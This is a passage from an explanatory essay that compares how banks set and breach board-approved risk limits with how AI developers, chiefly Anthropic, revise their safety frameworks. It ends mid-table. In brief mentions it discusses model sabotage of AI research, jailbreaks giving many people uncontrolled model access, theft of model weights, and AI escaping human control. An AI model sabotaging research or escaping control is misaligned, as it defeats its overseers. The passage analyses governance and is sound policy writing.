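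In February 2012, one of JPMorgan's risk gauges projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, which turned out to be about right. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since risk managers see many alarming numbers and most of them come to nothing. Still, the risk manager dismissed this estimate while the bank put into use a model that halved its measured risk.

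The unit also had no limits on concentration, so nothing required its traders to spread their bets.

Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said it had found a trading operation that "ignored limits on risk-taking" and hid losses. The Senate report also criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades (Los Angeles Times, 2013). The following year, the OCC adopted its heightened standards, which included written procedures for grading and reporting breaches.

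### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted in March 2021. Archegos was a private firm that invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Its lawyers conducted over 80 interviews, and Credit Suisse published their findings as *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

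Archegos bet on shares mainly through swaps, contracts under which it received any gains on a set of shares and paid any losses, without owning the shares. It gave Credit Suisse collateral, known as margin, in case it could not pay. Until 2019, margin averaged about 20% of the value of the swaps. Archegos then said that a competitor required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut its standard rate to 7.5%.

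The margin on each swap also stayed fixed in dollars. On a swap over $100 million of shares, Archegos would post $7.5 million. If the shares doubled in value, Credit Suisse would have $200 million at stake and still only $7.5 million of initial margin, so a 10% fall would cost $20 million. Positions regularly became large enough to give the bank the right to demand more margin, but the business never used that right.

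Credit Suisse's credit risk department, which was independent of the traders, set two main limits for Archegos. One covered potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes. The other covered the loss in a hypothetical market fall, at first a scenario called "Severe Equity Crash". At the old margin rate, Archegos's swaps had never exceeded the potential exposure limit. Things looked different in 2020:

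| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | More than $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July 2020 | Severe Equity Crash scenario | More than $600 million | $250 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Severe Equity Crash scenario | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | "Bad Week" scenario | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

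At the end of August 2020, the business proposed the change of scenario shown in the last row. It argued that the bank should judge Archegos by the milder "Bad Week" because Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and because Credit Suisse could end the swaps at a day's notice. The credit risk department agreed and used the milder scenario until February 2021, although Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit under it.

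Credit Suisse had changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and neither the credit risk department nor the business's own risk unit trusted the new figures. That distrust was a good reason to repair the measure, but it didn't justify staff ignoring it, because the scenario losses, calculated by a different method, pointed to the same danger.

That autumn Credit Suisse moved the swaps from one British subsidiary to another with a higher appetite for this kind of loss. It was winding down the first subsidiary anyway, so the move was not only a way around the limit. During the move, the business and the credit risk department twice argued for a temporary increase in the old subsidiary's appetite to accommodate Archegos, and a senior risk officer in Britain approved an increase without comment. When the swaps arrived at the new subsidiary in December, Archegos immediately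 put it over its $800 million appetite. Moving a position to a subsidiary with more room under its limit has much the same effect as raising a limit.

Early in 2021, the credit risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating and raised its limits. The potential exposure limit rose from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance allowed at most $10 million for a client with the new rating. The investment bank's chief risk officer approved the exception in February. The scenario limit doubled to $500 million.

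On paper, therefore, the people with power over these limits were mostly the right ones, because they did not work for the traders and could have refused. At Credit Suisse, however, they used that power chiefly to accommodate the client.

### Why nobody stopped Archegos

A similar failure had already cost Credit Suisse $214 million in March 2020, when another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted after far exceeding its limits. The board demanded an investigation and prompt remedies. One result was a new committee of senior executives to review risky clients. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, but set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not discuss the fund again until 8 March 2021.

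By then Archegos had $20 billion of positions in that part of the business, four times as much as the next-largest client. In February, the bank's engineers had calculated that applying its existing rules for other trades to Archegos's swaps would require $3 billion more margin. The head of the business's risk unit had an analyst draft looser rules that would require about $1.3 billion. Paul, Weiss found no evidence that the business had shared the larger figure with the credit risk department. On 8 March, the committee asked for a move to new margin rules within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for $250 million.

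Archegos ignored the proposal and cancelled three calls about it. Meanwhile it asked for surplus margin back, and Credit Suisse paid it $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March. Both the business and the credit risk department approved this. Archegos's largest holdings then fell sharply, and it defaulted on 26 March.

Fear of losing the client explains much of this. When the credit risk department suggested in February that Archegos post another $1 billion, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank settled for $500 million, most of it surplus that Archegos already held there. The head of the business's risk unit had previously been a salesperson covering Archegos. In 2020, a credit analyst had complained to his supervisor that the unit was short of reliable staff and run by "a salesperson learning the role". The analyst and his supervisor raised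 this with the unit, which said it was making progress.

The group's chief risk officer and the head of the investment bank both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March, two days before the default. If they remembered correctly, the two executives best placed to warn the board could not have done so in time.

According to the Credit Suisse report, the bank had adequate controls and its systems identified the danger, but staff failed to act. That conclusion is fairly favorable to the directors who commissioned the inquiry, since it puts most of the blame on people below them. But the report's dates and figures don't depend on that conclusion, and they show large breaches that lasted most of a year.

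### When nobody asks to raise the limit

A rule that only the board can raise a limit would have made little difference at SVB, because nobody proposed raising the EVE limit. Management exceeded it and then changed an assumption. At Credit Suisse, staff raised the limits about ten months after Archegos began regularly exceeding one of them. By then they had tolerated the breach, switched to a milder scenario and moved the swaps to another subsidiary.

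This order of events makes sense because raising a limit takes a decision, and usually a signature from somebody who may have to explain it later. An executive who would rather not face the board can leave its limit unchanged and let a breach run for another week without deciding or signing anything.

A bank could make it harder to delay action on serious breaches by setting a deadline for each one. If the exposure is still over the limit on that date, the traders have to start reducing it unless the board votes otherwise. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, the client could keep its positions for as long as the discussions lasted.

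A deadline does nothing about a changed measurement. For that, the bank would also have to restate its limit in the new model's terms, which would turn a 10% limit in the made-up example above into

10% × 4/13 ≈ 3.1%.

At 4%, the bank would still be in breach. For an AI developer, the equivalent assumption might be how much expertise an attacker starts with, which can also determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

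None of this would help if the directors wanted the risk themselves, as Judge Freeman's findings suggest SVB's board did.

### The banks that nobody investigates

The public record covers SVB, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse because they lost enormous sums. When a trading desk reaches its limit, is refused an increase and sells, there is no loss and no Senate hearing. If a hundred banks had serious breaches and ninety-seven cut their positions in time, the public would hear only about the other three. Inquiries can show how limits fail, but measuring how often they fail requires studies across many banks.

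The Credit Suisse case hints at why successful refusals of risky trades usually go unrecorded. In the autumn of 2020, the bank's swap desk repeatedly refused to trade certain shares with Archegos at the existing margin rates. The bank's total exposure to Archegos kept growing anyway, so the refusals are only a detail in the Paul, Weiss inquiry. A bank where similar refusals had been enough to prevent the losses would have had no reason to commission an inquiry.

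The clearest case of a limit that held comes from an unnamed bank in the Senior Supervisors Group's report. Its directors refused to raise its value-at-risk limit during the 2008 crisis, and the chair of its risk committee checked on the breach every week. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, the executives who reviewed Archegos in September 2020 did not discuss it again for more than five months.

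## Has board-approved risk appetite made banks safer, and is it worth the cost?

Board-approved risk appetite may have made banks safer, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers who compared many banks found that those with powerful, independent risk officers did better in the 2008 crisis, but they did not isolate the effect of the board approving a risk appetite statement. The cost is also uncertain. The OCC expects the boards of large national banks to approve these statements, but in December 2025 it proposed exempting most of those banks because of the burden. Its central estimate is that the exempted banks would save about $67 million a year in total.

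### Evidence from the 2008 crisis

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored around seventy large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had a member with banking experience. Pay is a useful measure because a company can easily appoint a risk officer and then ignore them, but is less likely to ignore one of its best-paid executives.

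The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about twelve days). Companies with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the full period, 1995 to 2010, a higher score also predicted lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets.

Who the risk officer reports to seems to matter as well. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid compared US banks' results in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had smaller share-price losses and a better return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as having many independent directors, mostly had no clear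 link to results or were linked to worse ones.

Financial expertise on the board did not protect banks either. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more independent directors who had a background in finance took more risk before the crisis and did much worse during it. This happened even though such directors can follow a discussion of value-at-risk and so might be expected to restrain executives. Minton and colleagues concluded that powerful chief executives picking experts who would agree with them did not explain the result.

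A more likely explanation is that the directors were doing their job for shareholders. Shareholders keep the gains when a risky strategy works, while depositors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers bear part of the loss when it fails. A competent board can therefore knowingly approve a risk appetite that is too high for everyone else. On this evidence, more directors with a banking background might have encouraged HBOS's risk-taking rather than saved the bank. The problem could be worse at an AI developer, because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt would be outside the company.

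Ellul and Yerramilli count banking experience on the risk committee as a strength, whereas Minton and colleagues associate financial expertise on the board with more risk. Both findings can be correct, because a score that combines several features can predict lower risk even if one of those features is associated with more risk. Nobody can therefore tell from the score alone which feature a bank should copy.

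### Careful banks may choose strong governance

A risk-averse bank will probably both lend cautiously and hire a strong risk officer, so anyone comparing it with other banks may wrongly credit the officer for the caution.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are 100 careful banks, each with a 2% chance of failing in a crisis, and 100 bold banks, each with a 10% chance. Eighty of the careful banks have their boards approve a risk appetite statement, but only twenty of the bold ones do. Suppose also that board approval does nothing at all. The expected failures are:

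- with board approval: 80 × 2% + 20 × 10% = 3.6 banks out of 100
- without it: 20 × 2% + 80 × 10% = 8.4 banks out of 100

A researcher who could not tell careful banks from bold ones would find that banks with board approval failed less than half as often as banks without it, and might recommend board approval to all banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli reduced one version of this problem by using each company's score from an earlier year, so that a bad year could not have caused the score. This does not correct for a cautious culture that lasts for many years. The bias can also run in the other direction, because banks with complicated risks need more risk management and supervisors order improvements at banks already in trouble. Strong governance may therefore be found at the riskiest banks.

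A law that forces an arrangement on banks that would not have chosen it helps show whether the arrangement makes banks safer. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board. Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and colleagues (2021) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that many large and complex banks already had one by choice, and that setting up a committee did not, on average, reduce a bank's risk.

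In their theory, a well-functioning committee can be valuable to a bank even if the bank's risk stays the same. A risk appetite statement can likewise be valuable without reducing risk, because it is meant to keep a bank at the level of risk its board chose. If directors accept losses of up to £6 billion in a severe recession and the bank has been taking risks that would lose it £3 billion, it could double its risk and still follow the statement.

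### Has anyone tested board approval itself?

Gontarek and Belghitar (2018), in *Risk Governance*, come closest to answering this question. They examined risk appetite practices, among other features, at US bank holding companies after the crisis, and reported that these practices were associated with better performance. But supervisors were by then pressing large banks to adopt such practices, and a bank that could adopt them well was probably well run in other ways. Banks also tend to adopt the statement, the limits and the board's vote together, so it is very hard to separate the effect of the vote from the effects of the rest.

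The other studies measure aspects of governance related to board approval, rather than approval itself. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk officer's standing and the risk committee's activity, Aebi and colleagues examined a reporting line, Minton and colleagues studied directors' backgrounds, and Stulz and colleagues looked at whether a committee existed. A bank could do well on all these measures even if its chief executive, rather than its board, approved the risk appetite statement.

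A better test would compare similar banks with similar statements, some approved by the board and some by executives, and count how often and for how long each bank exceeded its limits. Academics would struggle to do this because few banks publish a detailed statement and their lists of breaches are confidential. A simple comparison is also no longer possible among the largest banks, because their boards now normally approve the statements. Supervisors are better placed to run the test because they can read the statements, the minutes and the breach reports.

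The evidence from banks therefore supports giving an AI developer's head of risk high rank, good pay and direct access to the board more strongly than it supports any particular board vote. The case for the vote relies more on examples, such as the directors who refused to raise their bank's value-at-risk limit in 2008.

### Who would leave the OCC's standards

The OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion (Federal Register, 2025). The number of covered institutions would fall from 38 to eight. Some of these belong to the same group, so the number of separate banking organisations would fall from 31 to five.

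A smaller bank would stay covered if its parent company controlled a covered bank. The OCC could also apply the standards to a smaller bank if it decided the bank's operations were highly complex or otherwise presented a heightened risk. But when it adopted the standards in 2014, it said it would use this power only in "extraordinary circumstances".

The OCC first considered a threshold of $500 billion. It chose $700 billion to match a recent rule on bank capital, so the figure did not come from any study of which banks benefit from the standards.

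The OCC's main complaint is that the standards are extremely prescriptive. It says they give directors an "expansive administrative role", with duties such as approving the risk governance framework and any significant changes to it, the risk appetite statement, and a talent management programme. The OCC argues that without these duties, directors would have more time for core responsibilities such as overseeing strategy and understanding the bank's main risks.

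The argument is more convincing for some of the duties than for others. The talent programme has to include succession plans for the chief executive, the head of internal audit, the chief risk executives and their direct reports. Directors could reasonably leave some of that planning to managers. But approving the risk appetite statement is one of the main ways directors oversee the bank's risks, so it is odd to treat it as a distraction from that oversight.

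The OCC may see the risk appetite statement as more basic than the other standards. It asked the public whether exempted banks should keep some of the standards, depending on their size. In its example, even the smaller exempted banks would keep the statement, while only the larger ones would also keep the standards on limits and monitoring.

### What the standards cost

The OCC estimated that each exempted organisation would save 3,776 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. At $131 an hour, that comes to $494,656 per organisation, or about $12.8 million for all of them.

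The estimate is less reliable than its precision suggests. The OCC took the hours from its 2014 analysis, although it justifies the proposal partly by its experience since then. The hours also cover the standards as a whole, so the risk appetite statement must account for only some of them. The OCC used an hourly rate for employees because it assumed that they do much of the preparatory work. It acknowledges that a director's or chief executive's time costs far more, but it did not estimate how much of that time the standards require.

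Exempted banks might also cut staff, particularly where several units do overlapping work on risk. The OCC considered cuts ranging from zero to 20%, which would save up to another $220 million a year. It thought the most plausible outcome was a 10% cut, with no change at the three largest exempted banks. Together with the hours saved, that gives the central estimate of $67 million. Some of the staff who would be cut check other people's work. The standards were meant to provide that checking, so the OCC is counting its loss as part of the saving.

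How much good would the standards have to do to justify these costs? In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, puts the rescue of uninsured depositors after the bank failures of 2023 at over $20 billion. If a loss of that size is what the standards might prevent, they are worth keeping when

reduction in the yearly chance of such a loss × $20 billion > yearly cost.

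With the OCC's estimates, the break-even points are:

| What the exempted banks do | Savings per year | Reduction in yearly chance needed to justify the standards |
|---|---|---|
| No staff cuts | $13 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| Cut 10%, except the three largest | $67 million | 0.34 percentage points |
| All cut 10% | $123 million | 0.62 percentage points |
| All cut 20% | $233 million | 1.2 percentage points |

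On the central estimate, the standards would pay for themselves if they prevented one $20 billion loss every 300 years across all 26 exempted organisations.

This rough calculation leaves out directors' time and any good ideas that the standards discourage, as well as the damage that a bank failure does to the wider economy. But it suggests why the studies cannot settle the dispute. A reduction of a third of a percentage point would be enough to justify the standards but too small for any study of a few dozen banks to detect, so supporters of the standards cannot point to a measured benefit either.

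The OCC accepts that exempted banks might spend less on managing risk, but calls the danger low, partly because the proposal would not change its oversight of them. That reason is hard to reconcile with its plan, in the same notice, to move examiners at these banks away from operational processes and stop assessing the banks' governance against prescriptive standards.

### Why large banks want full repeal

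The OCC had received 19 comments by the deadline of 2 March 2026, and Banking Dive reported that most of the trade groups wanted it to abolish the standards or replace them with non-binding guidance. The American Bankers Association supported the higher threshold but preferred repeal (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold*, 2026). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, also supported the higher threshold and sent the OCC detailed revisions to make if it kept any of the standards.

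The Financial Services Forum's *Comment Letter on OCC Heightened Standards Proposal* (2026) makes the clearest case for repeal. The Forum represents the eight largest US banking groups and endorsed the Bank Policy Institute's revisions. It argues that if the standards waste directors' time at a medium-sized bank, they also waste it at the largest banks. The OCC had justified keeping the standards for the largest banks because those banks pose the greatest risk to the financial system. But the Forum points out that the OCC never compared the costs and benefits of keeping them with those of ordinary supervision.

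The Forum also objects to how the OCC can enforce the standards. Because the OCC issued them under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, it can take action against a bank for departing from a procedure even when the lapse poses no material financial risk. This gives banks a reason to spend money proving they followed the procedure. Two executives of Flagstar Bank, which has $87.5 billion in assets, told the OCC that examiners' expectations rose with every exam.

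A board that votes because an examiner will check the minutes may not think very hard about what it is approving. The HBOS board may have voted on its first group-wide risk appetite statement in this way.

The Forum's complaint about board approvals is weaker for risk appetite. It objects that the standards require the full board to make decisions that a committee or management could make, such as approving the bank's strategic plan each year. But the board's risk committee can already approve the risk appetite statement. The Forum still wants the OCC to remove prescriptive requirements for board approvals in general, and to presume that a bank can use its parent company's framework no matter how small a part of the group the bank is.

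After repeal, large banks would still have to meet the OCC's general safety standards, and their parent companies would still be subject to the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, which requires a risk committee. The Forum considers these rules enough and argues that a second set of detailed rules can fragment a banking group's risk management.

### Who objected, and why

Some of the opposition came from other bankers. The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, called for a threshold of $100 billion in its *Letter to the OCC Regarding Its Proposal to Modify the Threshold* (2026). The standards have never covered small banks. But Patrick Haggerty of Klaros Group, a financial advisory firm, told Banking Dive that small banks worry they will suffer most from the economic and regulatory consequences if large banks fail to control their risks.

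The Woodstock Institute, a non-profit that works on fair lending, criticized using size as a stand-in for complexity in its *Comment letter*. It argued that some banks between $50 billion and $700 billion are more complex than their size suggests, citing Silicon Valley Bank as an example. Better Markets, another non-profit, said the OCC had offered no evidence for such a large increase and should at least publish a new proposal with a proper analysis.

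Warren asked the OCC to withdraw the proposal. In her view, the exempted banks would face the same risk management standards as local community banks and take more risk to raise short-term profits and bonuses, and examiners would have less chance to catch problems early. The OCC responds that it still expects exempted banks to have robust arrangements suited to their size, complexity and risks.

Both sides cited the bank failures of 2023, which are weak evidence for either position. Warren noted that the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history happened that year, at banks towards the lower end of the range that the OCC wants to exempt. The Flagstar executives argued that the standards distract examiners from real risks and so could lead to more failures like Silicon Valley Bank's. But Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and Signature were all state-chartered, so the OCC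 did not supervise them and its standards did not apply. Their failures show that a bank far smaller than $700 billion can do enormous damage, but not whether the OCC's standards would have prevented it.

TD, which has about $400 billion in assets, is a fairer test. The ICBA argued that TD's serious failures to control money laundering show why banks of that size need enhanced standards. However, TD's main US bank is a national bank and was subject to the standards during much of the period when these failures occurred. An opponent of the standards could use the same case to argue that they don't work.

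### The Federal Reserve's shorter list

The Federal Reserve had already responded to a similar complaint in 2017, when it proposed new guidance for boards because directors were spending a lot of time on supervisory expectations that had little to do with their core responsibilities. It had also found that its expectations for directors were hard to tell apart from those for senior managers.

The final version, *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), covers bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It describes an effective board as one that:

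- sets clear and consistent direction on the company's strategy and risk appetite
- directs senior managers on what information it needs
- oversees senior managers and holds them accountable
- supports the independence and standing of risk management and internal audit
- has capable members and a suitable structure

The Federal Reserve shortened the list of things it wanted directors to do and kept approval of the risk appetite on it. The OCC started from much the same complaint about directors' time but named that approval as part of the burden. The Federal Reserve's approach seems better suited to the problem, because if directors have time for only a few decisions, they should probably decide for themselves how much risk the company takes.

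The Federal Reserve's guidance, which is not binding, would fill only part of the gap if the OCC exempted most banks. A national bank with $60 billion in assets, owned by a company not much larger, would fall outside both the OCC's standards and the guidance. At a $300 billion bank, the Federal Reserve would still look for the parent company's directors to approve the risk appetite, but nobody would specifically expect the bank's own board to do so.

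### What would change if the OCC went ahead

The higher threshold was not yet in force in August 2026, when the threshold in appendix D was still $50 billion. The OCC has moved faster in other areas. On 31 March, the OCC (2026) announced that it was rescinding its separate guidelines on recovery planning, under which large banks planned how they would restore their finances after severe stress. In August, the OCC and FDIC finalised rules directing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

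Haggerty does not expect exempted banks to drop their risk management practices. He told Banking Dive that more active board oversight of risk has become standard even at banks the OCC's standards do not cover, and that the question is whether the OCC needs a prescriptive, enforceable rule.

If he is right, most boards would go on approving the risk appetite statement, at least while memories of 2023 are fresh. The exemption would matter at a bank whose chief executive wanted to raise the risk appetite without asking the directors. Today an OCC examiner can cite a specific standard that calls for the board's approval. At an exempted bank, the examiner would have to argue that leaving the directors out was unsafe, possibly before the bank had lost any money.

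## Who can change AI safety frameworks, and what happened when they were revised?

Anthropic's board of directors must approve any change to the company's AI safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, executives decide on changes and the board can reverse their decisions. Requiring board approval has not kept Anthropic's promises fixed. The company has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. In the fourth revision, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

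Three of the published frameworks compare as follows:

| Framework | Who decides on changes | When a review is due | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No fixed date | The new text, on or before the day it takes effect, and a log of changes |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | At least once a year | An acknowledgement if it lowers safeguards because of a competitor |
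| Microsoft (February 2025) | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before the company adopts them | Every six months | Changes, where the company considers it appropriate |

Google DeepMind and Meta also expected to update the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind sends its plans for dealing with a dangerous model to internal councils, and Meta has a leadership team decide what to do with one. These arrangements cover decisions about models, not who may revise the framework.

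Anthropic's rule is the closest to a bank's, but a bank's board must also review its risk appetite statement every year. Anthropic's directors vote when the chief executive proposes a change, which may well be when executives find the existing text inconvenient.

### What Anthropic's board and trust approve

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's financially disinterested trustees elect most of the directors. The trustees can argue against a change but cannot formally veto it. Outsiders may first see a change on the day it takes effect.

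The board does not vote on most decisions under the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. Staff experts write the report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any training or release that depends on it can go ahead. They share the decision with the board and the trust afterwards. The equivalent in a bank would be for executives to judge whether the bank was within its risk appetite and tell the directors later.

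Anthropic requires both its board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". This gives the trustees a veto that they lack over the policy itself, in cases that rely on the argument executives under competitive pressure are most likely to use.

The veto applies only if somebody decides that marginal risk plays a "major" role in the decision. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk, it has to publish more. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and governments. That justification alone does not require the two votes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP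 v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes the votes as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, which is broader than the policy's wording.

Anthropic does not define "major", and the Responsible Scaling Officer uses judgment to interpret the policy. That officer also helps make the decision that might need the directors' approval. US bank rules similarly leave "significant" undefined.

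The votes also cover only the Risk Report, not the release of a model. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not explicitly require the board and the trust to approve that analysis. A company could close this gap by requiring the same two votes whenever it used the argument, in any document.

Directors have some other sources of information. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic must also show the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees.

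### The first revisions

Anthropic's board formally approved the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That rule has hardly changed since, although Anthropic has rewritten almost everything else in the policy.

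Under the first version, Anthropic also specified in advance the tests that would show whether a model had reached a capability threshold, and the board was to approve them. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced these tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

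This was probably true, but the directors gave up a lot of control. The board still approved the thresholds, while staff decided how to measure whether a model had reached one. An easier test can loosen a threshold, much as a new loss model can loosen a bank's limit.

Anthropic also reviewed how well it had kept to the policy in its first year. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs updates to the policy, lists the shortcomings it found:

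- It completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish a required sixfold safety margin, meant to catch dangerous abilities before a larger model reached them.

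Version 2.0 extended the deadline from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. HBOS similarly responded to breaches by raising its lending ceilings. Anthropic's breaches were much smaller, and it published them. Its explanation, that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests, was also reasonable. But when a company misses a deadline and then doubles it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the deadline was too short or merely inconvenient.

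Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, released in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic also withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that models don't develop dangerous abilities in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

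### The security change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect model weights against. ASL-3 was one of the AI Safety Levels into which Anthropic's policy then grouped safeguards, and it applied to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

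Anthropic made the change in a footnote and called it a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with the ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without its controls. A jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the controls, could give many people that access, and Anthropic considered this more likely than theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so theft by employees hardly affected the total risk. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model.

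The argument is reasonable, but an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people an uncontrolled model. The disagreement is about how likely such a theft is, and outsiders have little evidence on this. Credit Suisse also had arguments when it began assessing its client Archegos against a milder market crash. Both organisations made their standards easier to meet by choosing a less demanding scenario when the standards were about to matter.

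### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

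Version 3.0's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from Anthropic's own plans. One threshold concerns models that could help a team of experts make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The policy recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that the models do not make such an attack significantly more likely, which would probably require security good enough to stop well-funded thieves. Anthropic itself plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, study the most worrying routes to an attack, and advise policymakers about them.

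Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement, including that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such a study ends.

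Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

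The ambiguity of the thresholds is a better argument for rewriting them than for removing the consequences of reaching one. Anthropic already handled doubtful cases by applying the stronger safeguards, and it described the ASL-3 safeguards as feasible at a reasonable cost. The argument that some safeguards are impossible is also odd. If a company promises not to proceed without a safeguard and then finds that it cannot build it, keeping the promise means stopping, and this is when a promise to pause matters most.

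The collective-action argument is harder to dismiss, because a pause by one company could make things worse. But Anthropic wrote in the same document that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation, with the board voting on whether it applied.

Changing a rule before it binds can be reasonable, as when a bank updates outdated limits, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. But it had little margin left. Two weeks before the change, on 10 February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been reached.

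Critics have focused on the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicises a statement that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic answers that it has to be near the front to influence how others behave. Any developer can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all do.

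Version 3.0 did add duties to produce the Risk Reports, hold the votes on marginal risk, and get outside review of some reports. It also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. It shares the roadmap with the board and the trust but can change it without their approval. Moving an obligation from the policy to the roadmap therefore takes it out of the board's control.

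### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, and tied them to what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach its threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
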